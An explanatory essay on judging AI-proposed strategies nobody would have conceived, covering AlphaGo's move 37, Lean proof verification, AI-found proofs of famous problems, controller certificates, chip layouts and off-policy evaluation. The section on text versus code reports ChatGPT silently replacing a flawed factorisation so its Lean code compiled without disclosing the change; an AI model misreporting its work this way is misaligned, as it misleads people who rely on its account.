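# Evaluating and trusting AI-proposed strategies that no human would have conceived

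## What makes a strategy one that no human would have conceived, and why is it hard to judge?

Some computer programs that learn from data or practice now propose strategies that no person has tried. A strategy here means any plan for reaching a goal, such as a move in a game, a mathematical proof, the design of a machine or a way to manage a forest. People usually judge a plan by comparing it with what has worked before or by asking someone with long experience. Neither method helps much when nobody has done anything like it.

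The best-known example is a single move in Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround the most territory. In March 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind matched its program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo won four of the five games. At move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that players normally use a shoulder hit to press the opponent's stones down and reduce their influence. Played so far from the edge, it seemed to give Lee territory. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere. One viewer in the online forum thread *what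 was so great about move 37* took this to mean that Redmond thought someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee spent more than 12 minutes on his reply and went on to lose the game.

DeepMind's engineers then looked up the program's estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, which was 1 in 10,000. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) traces that number to a component of AlphaGo that DeepMind had trained on about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. For any position, this component gives the probability that such a player would choose each move. The figure therefore describes how people play and doesn't measure whether the move was good. Google reported after the match that Lee's own move 78 had the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and he played it three days later in the fourth game, which he won. "No human would have conceived it" is therefore best read as a matter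 of degree, meaning that a move is very unlikely given how people have played so far.

### Imitation, self-play and search

AlphaGo arrived at move 37 partly through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Suppose a warden looks after a pond with an invasive weed. Each spring the pond is in one of two *states*, with the weed either sparse or dense. The warden then chooses between two *actions*. Clearing the weed guarantees a sparse pond next spring, and leaving it guarantees a dense one. Each action is followed by a *reward*, which is a number, and the goal is to make the total reward as large as possible. Here the reward is 10 points for a spring with sparse weed and 2 for a spring with dense weed, minus 5 if the warden clears the weed. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

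Suppose all the wardens in the district clear dense weed and leave sparse weed alone. Their yearly scores alternate between 10 points and minus 3, an average of 3.5. A warden who clears every spring, even when the pond looks fine, would get 5 points a year once the weed is sparse. A program would find this policy if it tried both actions in both states and tracked the long-run totals, but not if it learned only to copy the district's records, because they contain no spring in which anyone cleared a sparse pond.

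In Go, the state is the position on the board, the actions are the legal moves, and the reward comes only at the end, for a win or a loss. DeepMind first trained a policy to copy human moves. According to Dean, it won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program that rarely beat the strongest amateurs. DeepMind then had the policy play against earlier versions of itself, making the moves it played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. After more than a million of these games, it won 85% of its games against Pachi. DeepMind used another 30 million games to train a second component, the value function, to estimate which player would win from a given position.

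The last ingredient in AlphaGo was search. A game of Go lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions, so AlphaGo could examine only a tiny part of it and needed a way to choose which moves to explore. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give the rule for a later version of the program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average estimate of winning from the positions searched so far beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy gives the move in advance and N is the number of times the search has tried it.

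The arithmetic shows how the search comes to try an improbable move. A favoured move with P = 0.3 starts with a bonus 3,000 times larger than that of a rare move with P = 0.0001, but its bonus shrinks with every visit, and after 2,999 visits the two are equal. If the favoured move's Q turns out mediocre, the search tries the rare move much sooner. If the positions beyond the rare move then score well, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. In AlphaGo the moves to consider came from the imitation policy, so human habit determined which moves the search tried first, while self-play strongly influenced which ones it went on to favour. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the program must have learned the value of move 37 in self-play, but might easily have missed it. Training involves chance, and another run might never have explored such moves.

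DeepMind later removed the human games altogether. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, given only the rules, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The network that more closely matched expert play was therefore the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then shifted to variations that nobody had known. Yet it was late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things a human beginner learns. It is safe to assume that a person who plays expert corner sequences knows about ladders. Much ordinary trust in experts rests on inferences like this,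 but they are unsafe with a program that taught itself.

### Easy to check, accepted once explained, or opaque

Strategies that surprise people differ a great deal in how hard they are to accept.

Some strategies that no human would have conceived are easy to check. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that searches for better algorithms, had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Such a method is a fixed list of multiplications and additions, so a reader can use algebra to check that every entry of the answer is right, and can count the steps. Neither check depends on where the idea came from. AI-generated proofs are also easy to check if a computer can verify each line.

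Other strategies look odd until someone explains them. Clearing a pond that looks clean is one example, because the calculation behind it takes a minute and would convince most people. A real example comes from the video game Dota 2, where OpenAI's program OpenAI Five gave its support characters a lot of gold and experience early on, though human teams usually put those characters last. Any player can understand that strategy and try it. Chess grandmasters have also adopted some ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi.

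Other strategies are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they work in enough detail to judge them. Move 37 is probably one of these. The main developer of KataGo, a Go program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, wrote in *what was so great about move 37* that the sequences following the move are not complicated, but that judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having 50 to 100 moves later takes a kind of intuition that nobody can usefully put into words. Go Magic explains that the stone linked distant parts of the board and supported several weak groups. This may well be true, but it would not tell a player when to make such a move again, and KataGo's developer warns that explanations of this sort tend to stop curiosity without teaching anything. The developer thinks that if today's professionals have a better feel for the move, they got it mostly from practice with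 strong programs. An amateur in the same thread said that some opening variations have disappeared from ordinary play because players "have been told they are now bad".

A strategy can be opaque but easy to check. For example, people can confirm that a multiplication method works without knowing why it has the form it has. Opacity becomes a serious problem when the strategy is also hard to check, as is usually the case outside mathematics.

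### Three questions

"Is it a good strategy?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

1. Does the strategy achieve the stated objective?
2. Is that objective what people want?
3. Will the result hold under the conditions of use?

The *objective* is the measurable quantity a system is designed to maximise, and a judge who assumes the wrong objective will misread the system's play. AlphaGo's objective was to win, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Commentators who were counting points took some of its late moves in the second game for slack play or blunders, but they may just have been safe ways to finish.

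In Go, winning is also what the players want, but the warden's points leave out the newts that breed in the weed, so a policy could earn the highest possible total and still be one that the warden would reject on seeing the pond. Conservation has many such cases. Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence* describes underwater robots that Australian scientists built to recognise crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and kill them by injection. Finding and killing the starfish is a technical problem, but it is less clear whether anyone should want this done, since the starfish is native to the reef. The ecologist Erle Ellis finds the idea of automatic killing in the name of nature "a little disturbing". The historian Laura Martin objects that people present decisions about which species may live in a place as purely technical, when they are social and political. Ellis and Martin co-wrote a thought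 experiment about a "wildness creator", an AI that would look after wild land on its own. Ellis is drawn to the idea that machine learning might find methods which "have not occurred to us, and would not", but a new method would not answer Martin's objection.

The third question is whether a strategy shown to work under one set of conditions will still work where people use it. In the pond calculations, clearing always works and always subtracts 5 points. If in practice floods carry in fresh weed from upstream, or that penalty doubles, clearing every spring can become worse than doing nothing, and rechecking the original calculations would not reveal this.

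### What an expert's surprise is worth

Surprise measures how far a strategy lies from past practice. That is useful to know, but it answers none of the three questions, and the match in Seoul shows how badly it can mislead even on the first. Commentators thought move 37 was a mistake, but it was a good move. In the fourth game, AlphaGo's reply to Lee's move 78 looked like a mistake and was one, and AlphaGo lost. AlphaGo played another strange move early in the fifth game. Hassabis, who ran the company that built AlphaGo, already knew the final result when he wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) that this move "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move", and he still could not say which it was.

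Experts can also be wrong when they admire a move. Professionals called Lee's move 78 brilliant, and it won the game. But Go Magic reports that, according to analysis by modern programs, AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after the move, which worked only because AlphaGo failed to find the right reply.

Taken alone, surprise should count somewhat against a strategy. Of the 250 or so moves available at a given turn in Go, most are ones no strong player would make, and most of those are bad. A program that chose moves at random would surprise commentators often. Move 37 deserved a second look because of AlphaGo's record. It had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 the previous October, and Lee the day before. But even a program with a good record can make a bad move, as AlphaGo did in the fourth game, which it lost.

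How much weight to give an expert's objection also depends on its basis. The best humans are now weaker overall than the best programs. Lantz reports in *go lives* that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat KataGo by two games to one in 2026, but only after receiving a two-stone handicap, worth about one extra move at the start. KataGo's developer says that professionals can still sometimes out-calculate the top programs in sharp tactical fights, but that nobody outplays them at judging slow, long-term advantages. A professional's objection therefore deserves more weight when they can show the exact sequence that refutes a move than when they say only that the shape looks wrong, because the second objection relies on the kind of judgment in which the programs are furthest ahead.

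Go is about the easiest case in which to judge such a strategy. Its rules are fixed and fully known, so a program can practise on the real game. There is one reward, and nobody disputes who won. Anyone with a computer can also set up the position again and have a stronger program examine it. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move 37. People still disagree about how much the move mattered. Hassabis calls it decisive and says that a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win. KataGo's developer finds that the program's assessment of the game hardly changes around move 37 and that AlphaGo had other moves about as good. The developer's account is better supported because it rests on direct analysis with a stronger player. A manager who tries a new policy on a fishery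 or a forest has no stronger program to check it with and cannot restore the starting conditions to try again. The results may take decades to arrive, and people may then disagree about whether the policy succeeded.

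## When can a strategy be checked without being understood?

People can often confirm that an answer is right without knowing how anyone found it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone looking for them could divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd try, with 83. Confirming that the answer is 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication. This gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. With two primes of 300 digits each, a laptop can still do the multiplication in an instant, while trying one divisor after another would take far longer than the age of the universe. Better search methods narrow the gap, and computer scientists ask how far it can close. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* explains that this question, known as P versus NP, is in essence whether problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve.

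The pair 83 and 97 is a *certificate* for the claim that 8,051 is not prime. A certificate lets people confirm a claim with a simple procedure, without trusting whoever made it. If 8,051 were prime, no two whole numbers above 1 would multiply to give it, so a pair that does proves the claim. The multiplication is also simple enough that people can be sure they have done it correctly. The pair would be equally good whether it came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a program that nobody can follow.

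Many claims have no certificate small enough to use. Proving that AlphaGo's move 37 was the best on the board would require covering Lee Sedol's possible replies at every later turn, and there are far too many Go positions for that. A stronger program's assessment is useful evidence, but relying on it requires trusting the program. Certificates are most developed in mathematics, because a complete proof is itself a certificate.

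### How Lean checks a proof

When a proof is written on paper, people have to check it, and they get tired and skip steps. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and then said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales started a project to have a computer check the proof instead, and the project took from 2003 to 2014.

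AI has made the problem more pressing because its wrong proofs look as convincing as its right ones. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, which warned readers, but that AI "has broken that signal".

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. It works in stages, which a claim from school algebra can illustrate: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

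Someone first writes the *formal statement*: for every real number x, if −1 ≤ x, then 0 ≤ x³ − x² − x + 1. Every term in it, including "real number", has an exact definition in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

The *proof code* comes next. On paper, the proof is that the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), that a square is never negative, and that x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1. In Lean, an author can spell out these steps or use small programs called tactics to search for them. A large component, the elaborator, then expands the code into a complete proof in a very basic language, in which every step applies one of a fixed set of rules.

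Finally, a small program called the *kernel* checks the complete proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. The AI, the tactics and the elaborator are large and may all contain mistakes, but the kernel should reject any faulty proof that results. This makes Lean useful for AI, because people need to trust only the kernel.

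A proof can still fool people if it contains a placeholder for a missing step, which Lean calls "sorry", or assumes something as an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks for these problems. One command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list should contain only Lean's three standard ones. The guide groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which need more care. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file, and comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and checks that it proves the statement in that file.

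The kernel is software too, and it has had bugs. In July 2026, its developers fixed a flaw that could have let someone use a deliberately deceptive file to pass off a false theorem as proved, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). An independent checker called nanoda did not have this flaw. Developers write several kernels in different programming languages because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs these checkers on a shared set of tests, lists more than a dozen, including variants.

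### Two famous problems

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations require a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to continue doing so, or allow its speed to grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the speed can grow without limit. In the proof's example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms and spirals inward, growing longer, thinner and faster as it shrinks, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

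OpenAI gave the problem to groups of AI agents, copies of a model that work in parallel and exchange messages. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

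Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, thinks the 17 hours spent on formalisation deserve more attention than they got. In 2005 two specialists estimated that a person needed about 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the 166 pages of OpenAI's paper would have taken 132,800 hours. Cook describes the saving as four orders of magnitude. The comparison is rough, since the factor of 20 is a guess and the 17 hours are elapsed time on a lot of hardware. Still, checking the paper this way no longer takes a person what would be, by this estimate, 60 or so working years, which few people would have spent on one paper.

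Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a solution from an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force could be rough, which the prize rules do not allow. OpenAI's agents found a way to keep it smooth.

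Even so, specialists found the paper close to unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it "is not written for humans" and does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to understand anything from it. Neither thought it was wrong. The Lean code had compiled, and Gómez-Serrano said the consensus that the result is correct was based on this.

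The second case went further. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every point where the function equals zero lies on a single vertical line in the complex plane, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

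According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge chose the general approach and Claude supplied key steps. Alpöge wrote in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He later said the code was full of garbage and he should have cleaned it up first. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean and the organisation behind Mathlib said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

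What they and others did shows how much can be established about an argument that nobody has read. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof described as verified in Lean, and Xataka gives the answers for this proof.

Someone still has to check that the statement being proved is the right one. The proof used Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which fits on one line and which Alpöge did not write.

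Dozens of people checked that the code compiles, and they got the same file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT did the same for all 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

The comparator tool confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the hypothesis.

Several independent kernels accepted the proof, which is evidence that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. One of them, nanoda, took about 28 minutes. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Mint adds that the checks used an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

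Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero", and Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain. After four years, the twelve referees of the Kepler proof were only about as certain as Maynard, even though they were reading an argument that its authors understood.

Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have published the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, writing that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". The proof could be correct on either view. A separate question is whether a proof counts as knowledge only if it is short enough for a person to survey.

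### Is the statement the intended one?

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement in Mathlib more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Excluding 1 looks odd to a mathematician because the zeta function has no value there. But Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, and the exclusion keeps that value from affecting the statement. Formal statements are full of small conventions like this, so someone who knows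 both Lean and the subject has to read them.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the joint statement of November 21 certified "both the statement and the proof", so Hindustan Times was mistaken about the hypothesis when it wrote, several days after the announcement, that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming the statement. Sutherland added a different kind of test by checking whether the proof could also yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good way to look for a faulty definition because some of the equivalents do not mention the zeta function, such as an inequality that Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002 about the sum of the divisors of a whole number. If the formal definition of zeta contained a mistake, attempts to derive them would probably fail.

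The Navier–Stokes problem takes longer to state. A formal version has to define a smooth force, finite energy and the breakdown of a solution, and specify how quickly the force fades far from the origin. A mistake in any of these could turn a hard problem into an easy one.

Even when a formal statement is exactly right, it may not be the question that interested people most. The official description of the problem offers four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them settles it. OpenAI proved C and D, in which an outside force may act on the fluid. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. But a reader might have thought the question was whether a fluid can break down with no outside force acting on it, and the September proof does not answer that. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University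 addressed that question in a 79-page paper on November 20. According to Hindustan Times, their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, so other people could not then check the whole proof.

### Does the text match the code?

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in English and in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that checking one version does not check the other.

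In one example, ChatGPT was given a wrong proof of a claim about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked to write the same argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which fails at x = 0, where it gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT returned Lean code that compiled because it used the correct factorisation instead, without mentioning the change. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

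This is because the AI takes the written proof as a guide, then writes, tests, and revises Lean code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop measures how closely the code follows the written proof, and if that proof contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of OpenAI's text with the code. One lemma in the text bounds the size of a solution and its first m derivatives by the size of the input and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives of the input, so it is weaker. The difference comes from an infinite sum over the points of a two-dimensional grid. In the text, the term for a point at distance r shrinks like 1/r³. The number of grid points at about that distance grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about 1/r², and the total is finite. The Lean proof uses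 one more derivative to get terms that shrink like 1/r⁴, whose sum is also finite.

The text's four-derivative bound follows from an earlier estimate that both versions depend on, and a mathematician can confirm this by hand in a few minutes. But the Lean code does not certify the bound, so anyone who uses it elsewhere is relying on the text.

Their other main example is less of a technicality. To show that two solutions to the equations are the same, the proof needs a bound on the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. The text's bound depends on one measure of how far apart the two velocities are. The code's bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, so neither bound can replace the other. The text's argument cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the code's argument takes an indirect route that needs only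 an easier special case. This may have saved the AI from formalising the harder theorem.

The criticism by Bastounis and colleagues does not threaten the result. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the text is wrong. The consensus that Gómez-Serrano described in September also rested on the code, so their criticism does not undermine it. They are right, however, to reject the belief that Lean has also verified the 166-page text. They conclude that the text needs the same peer review as any other paper.

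Bastounis and colleagues argue that having an AI translate the Lean proof back into English, and publishing that, would leave the same problem in the other direction, because someone would have to check the new translation. They also argue that there can be no general solution. Translating mathematical prose faithfully means resolving its ambiguities, and they classify this task as harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in every case.

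This last argument matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it rules out only a method that works for every possible text. People just need to compare particular texts with particular code, as Bastounis and colleagues did. They describe the manual work as delicate and very time-consuming, but when they asked ChatGPT about the two passages, it identified each mismatch in a little over three minutes. Authors could also link each lemma in a paper to a Lean theorem that states the same result and mark the lemmas that have none, so that readers know which parts of the text to take on trust.

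The point also applies outside mathematics. An AI system that proposes a plan will often explain it too. If a check covers only the plan, the explanation remains untested, however good the plan turns out to be.

### Certificates for controllers

A *controller* is a policy that reads measurements and issues commands, often many times a second, to keep something like a drone or a power plant in the desired state. Any proof about a controller, unlike a proof about prime numbers, has to include a description of the thing it controls.

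Suppose x is how far a machine has drifted from its target and u is the correction its controller applies. At each step, x becomes 1.2x + u. With no correction, the drift grows by 20% a step and reaches about six times its original size after ten steps. The simple rule u = −0.7x would leave 0.5x, halving the drift at each step.

Now suppose that a neural network nobody understands chooses u instead, but its output is always within 0.3|x| of −0.7x, where |x| is the size of the drift regardless of direction. After one step, the drift is 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.3|x|, so its size is at most 0.8|x|. The drift therefore shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, and at most 11% of it is left after ten steps. The same argument covers every policy that stays within this range, including ones whose choices look bizarre.

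In this example |x| is a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step. A Lyapunov function together with a proof that it always shrinks is a *Lyapunov certificate*. A suitable function can be hard to find for complicated machines, so researchers often train a second neural network to propose one. As with the factors of 8,051, it doesn't matter how the function was found, as long as it passes the check.

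The check requires proof that the network's output stays within the band for every x in the operating range. Testing a million values would leave gaps between them, so verification software works with whole intervals. For x between 1.0 and 1.1, for example, the band runs from −x to −0.4x, so it is enough to prove that the output stays between −1.0 and −0.44. The software takes the interval through the network layer by layer and calculates limits that the output cannot exceed. If the limits lie inside the band, the interval passes. If they are too wide to tell, the software splits the interval in two and repeats the calculation on each half. Intervals that touch zero need a separate argument, because the band narrows to zero width there.

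A machine with one variable is easy to check. If the software divides each variable's range into ten intervals, two variables give 100 boxes to check, six give a million, and twelve give a trillion. Better methods avoid checking most of the boxes, but the difficulty still tends to rise steeply with the number of variables and the size of the network.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verification method called Reluplex and applied it to 45 neural networks from an experimental system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 internal units. The researchers proved some of the properties they checked and found counterexamples to others. These properties concerned the advice a network gives in a particular situation, so the proofs did not show that two aircraft would stay apart.

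Later work dealt with the controller and the machine together. In 2024, Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues trained neural-network controllers along with their Lyapunov functions and verified both. One of their systems was a simplified drone that moves only in a vertical plane, so six numbers describe its state: two for its position, one for its tilt, and three for how fast each is changing. They also verified controllers that cannot observe the whole state and must estimate it from sensor readings. The guarantees hold for a limited region of starting states, from which the controller provably brings the drone back to its target.

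A fishery model that follows a few species in several age groups has more variables than the model of that drone, but the main obstacle is that the guarantee depends on measured numbers. The certificate in the example assumes a factor of 1.2, which someone has to measure on the machine. If the true factor is 1.8, the rule u = −0.7x leaves 1.1x, and the drift grows by 10% a step. A network at one edge of the permitted band would still shrink the drift to 0.8|x|, but one at the other edge would increase it to 1.4|x|, so the guarantee fails even though the proof is still correct.

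Engineers can allow for some of this in advance. If the true factor is a, each step multiplies the drift by at most |a − 0.7| + 0.3, which is less than 1 whenever a is between 0 and 1.4. A designer who knows only that a is between 1.0 and 1.3 can guarantee that the drift will shrink by at least 10% a step. Outside disturbances weaken this guarantee. If a is 1.2 and gusts of wind add at most 0.1 to the drift at each step, the drift after one step is at most 0.8|x| + 0.1. It may never die away completely, but it will settle to a level of 0.5 or less.

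These allowances are only as reliable as the ranges they are based on. An engineer can measure a motor's response on a test bench, whereas a fisheries manager may have only a few decades of noisy catch data and several competing models. A Lyapunov certificate also won't show whether the model left something out.

### Google's chip layouts

In other cases people can measure a machine's proposal directly and still disagree about what the measurements show, as in the long argument over Google's AI-designed chip layouts.

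A modern chip contains large blocks, mostly memory, and a huge number of small components, all connected by wires. The position of the blocks affects the length of the wires, and so the chip's speed and power use. In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a reinforcement learning system that places the blocks one at a time. It receives a reward when the layout is complete, based on estimates of wire length and crowding. They reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts that matched or beat human experts' layouts in power, performance and area. Google later used the method for several generations of its own AI chips.

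Engineers can easily check whether a layout works without understanding why the system put a block in a particular place. Standard design software calculates the wire lengths, delays and power consumption, and flags any broken design rules. The dispute was about the further claim that the method is better than the alternatives.

In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an attempt to reproduce Google's method, using the code Google had released and filling in the missing parts themselves. On publicly available designs, they found that the method was often outperformed by a commercial tool and by simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. They also found that Google's method benefited from receiving an initial layout made by other software, which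 raised the question of how much of its performance came from learning.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that this was not a fair test of their method. They said the San Diego team had not pre-trained the system on other chips, had used far less computing power, had stopped the training too early, and had tested it on designs that used older manufacturing technology. *Nature* had meanwhile looked into complaints about the original paper, and in September 2024 it published an addendum but did not retract the paper.

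The complaint about pre-training is serious because the method's main promise was that it would improve with experience of other chips, and a test without that experience is little evidence about that promise. But the critics had a serious point too, because many of the original comparisons involved Google's confidential designs, so outsiders could not rerun them or try a stronger baseline on the same blocks. The chips Google has made show that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not what simulated annealing or a commercial tool would have achieved on those blocks with the same starting layout and amount of computing.

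A certificate could settle the matter in principle. If someone proved that every layout of a given block needs at least 10 metres of wire, a layout with 10.1 metres would be within 1% of the shortest possible, regardless of who or what made it. For real chips, the limits that people can prove are generally much too loose to be useful here. People therefore have to compare methods, and the result depends on which methods they include, how hard they try to make each one work, and which chips they use for the test. The two sides did not agree on these choices before running anything, though they could have.

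## Can records of past human decisions show how a new strategy would perform?

Engineers could measure Google's chip layouts before manufacturing the chips. Doctors can't give a patient an untested series of treatments just to see how well it works, and a forest manager might wait decades for the result. But they often have records of the condition a patient or forest was in, what the doctor or manager did, and what happened next. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these records to estimate how a new policy would perform, even though a different policy produced the records. Much of what researchers know about its limits comes from work on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

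### Reweighting old decisions

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients who looked alike when they arrived. Doctors gave 20 of them a drug, and 15 of those survived. Of the other 80, 48 survived. Someone proposes giving the drug to every such patient. The new policy is five times as likely as the doctors were to treat a given patient (100% versus 20%), so the estimate counts each treated patient five times and leaves out the untreated patients. This gives 5 × 15 = 75 survivors, compared with the 63 who actually survived.

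This method is *importance sampling*. It also works for a series of decisions, and Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the general formula:

V = (1/N) × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N)

V is the estimated value of the new policy, N is the number of patients, R is a patient's total reward and w is that patient's weight. The weight is the product of one factor for each decision. Each factor is the probability that the new policy would take the action the doctor took, divided by the probability that doctors take that action for a patient in that state.

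The formula requires *overlap*, meaning that past decision-makers sometimes took the actions the new policy recommends in the states where it recommends them. If no doctor ever gave the drug to such patients, the records contain no treated patients to count five times.

Overlap shrinks quickly over a series of decisions. If the new policy recommends exactly one action each time, a record keeps a weight above zero only if the doctor followed the policy at every decision. The table shows this effect over ten decisions in a database of 96,000 patients.

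| How often doctors took the recommended action at each decision | Share of records that follow the policy throughout | Expected number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | about 33,500 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | about 94 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | about 0.00001 |

In the last row, almost certainly no record would match, so the estimate would be zero. If one matched by luck and the patient survived, earning a reward of 100, the record's weight of ten billion would push the estimate to about 10 million, even though no policy can score more than 100.

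For a strategy that no human would have conceived, the formula divides by a tiny probability. The more novel the strategy, the fewer records follow it and the more the estimate depends on each one. The problem is worse for ecosystems. A hospital has records of thousands of patients, but a fishery with 40 years of annual quotas has a single record of 40 decisions.

Researchers usually limit the effect of the huge weights by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N, a method called *weighted* importance sampling. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes, but it also introduces bias. If only one record matches the new strategy, for example, the estimate equals that patient's outcome. The bias shrinks only as matching records accumulate.

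A low *effective sample size* is a useful warning sign. This is the number of equally weighted records that would carry about as much information as the weighted records do. A common formula squares the sum of the weights and divides the result by the sum of their squares. If one record has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4.

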